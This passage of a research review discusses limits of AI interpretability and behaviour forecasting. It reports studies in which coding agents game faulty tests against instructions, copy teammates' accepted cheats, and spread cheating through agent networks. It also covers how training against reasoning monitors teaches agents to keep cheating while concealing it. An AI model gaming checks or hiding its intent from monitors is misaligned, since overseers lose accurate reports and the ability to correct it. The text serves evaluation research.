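Several explanations can fit a trained network equally well, and comparison with random networks doesn't solve this deeper problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a tiny network whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. When a researcher disables B by setting it to 0, the output still equals X, so A seems to explain the behaviour. Disabling A instead gives equally good evidence that B explains it.

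These explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose that in a new environment something keeps A at 1 whatever the input. Someone who thinks B alone determines the output will predict 0 when X is 0, but the network will produce 1. Researchers can find the right explanation in this example by also setting A and B to 1, one at a time, but in a large model nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the possible explanations.

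A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while missing most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Many of these mistakes are easy to catch. Twenty random copies of a model are enough for p to fall below 0.05, and researchers can often randomise the model's activations instead of its weights, which takes little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses for later tests. A forecast that comes true on new data is another good safeguard, because an explanation that fits only by accident is unlikely to predict an error as specific as the one that Gurnee and colleagues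 caused by inserting "@@" into a line of prose.

### Other agents as part of the environment

Even a complete and correct explanation of a model doesn't cover what people and other systems will do around it. A commenter on Park's essay makes this objection to Park's critics. The dangerous effects of an AI may depend on long chains of events in the outside world, which nobody can read from its activations.

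For example, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test was wrong, so the agents could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade this and told them to report any task they could not complete. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' code from the previous round, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

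Only part of the rise from 7% to 94% came from the teammates' example. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading this sentence. A later experiment gives a fairer comparison because it changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

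Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that the models may rank differently in other settings, because in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An agent that sees an accepted cheat could infer that cheating is allowed or learn how to cheat. Vaid found evidence of both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was the same. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

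Vaid also used a probe on an open Llama model to look for the idea that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0, the reading for an agent working alone, to 1, the reading for an agent given explicit permission, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label matters. A company could perhaps use the probe to detect that its agents were beginning to treat cheating as allowed, but only once they were already in that situation.

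Small influences between agents can add up. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a share r of agents cheat and neighbours are independent, the chance that an agent has at least one cheating neighbour is

q = 1 − (1 − r)⁶,

and the expected share of cheaters in the next round is

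0.44q + 0.02(1 − q).

When 11% of agents cheat, about half of all agents have a cheating neighbour, so the formula predicts that 23% will cheat in the next round. In the real networks, the rate started at 11% and took three more rounds to reach 30%. The formula probably overestimates the speed because a quarter of the agents were planted to stay honest and, in half the networks, an agent's neighbours were neighbours of one another.

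Developers can include such groups in their tests, as Vaid recommends. A teammate's code is input to the model, so evaluators can supply it before release. Knowing the cause also allows forecasts about new cases. Someone who knew that agents treat acceptance as permission could have guessed that the sentence about visible tests would increase cheating even without teammates.

It is much harder to forecast how often this will happen in real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The choice of problem also mattered a great deal, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

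### Memory and learning after release

An agent's own past is also part of its environment. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In this experiment, most of the effect disappeared without the original conversation.

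These agents all had the same weights, so an audit of the weights alone could not have told them apart. An agent that keeps a full record of weeks of work will probably behave more like the agents in the long conversation than like those that had only notes. Companies could test for this by starting evaluations from realistic records of past work instead of an empty conversation.

Further training is a bigger problem for forecasts, because it changes the weights as well. If a company trains its next model on work that an automatic check has accepted, any cheats the check missed become training examples. Vaid considers it an open question whether this would cause lasting misalignment. The company could score the data with a persona vector or a similar tool before training. It would also have to repeat its audit afterwards, because probes and feature labels made for the old weights may not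 fit the new ones.

### Signals that training makes less informative

Training can also weaken the evidence behind a forecast. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which a monitor that read agents' written reasoning was good at detecting cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained strongly against it, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention.

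Someone who read only the agents' reasoning could have thought that they had stopped cheating. If s is the rate at which a model cheats and d is the share of those cases in which its reasoning reveals the cheating, a reader of the reasoning sees a rate of

s × d.

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of tasks and reveals it in 80% of those cases, so the visible cheating rate is 8%. If training lowers the disclosure rate to 40% without changing how often the model cheats, the visible rate falls to 4%. Cheating seems to have halved, but the model cheats as often as before. Penalising what the model writes directly affects how often it reveals cheating, so a fall in the visible rate is no longer good evidence that it cheats less.

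Not penalising written reasoning helps, but may not be enough. Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which models learned to conceal cheating even though only their final actions were penalised, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that this Google model's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often evade monitoring when motivated, with some loss of performance on hard tasks.

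Readings of a model's internals may have an advantage here. A commenter on Nanda's post points out that companies train their products intensively to sound friendly, while researchers' model organisms get much less of this training. What a commercial model writes about itself may therefore be less trustworthy than academic experiments suggest, and its activations more trustworthy by comparison. This advantage lasts only while developers don't train against the activations too. Even choosing between versions of a model by their probe readings exerts some pressure, because it favours versions whose faults the probe misses as well as versions that are better. To keep a probe informative, a developer could reserve it for a final check and use other measures to guide training.
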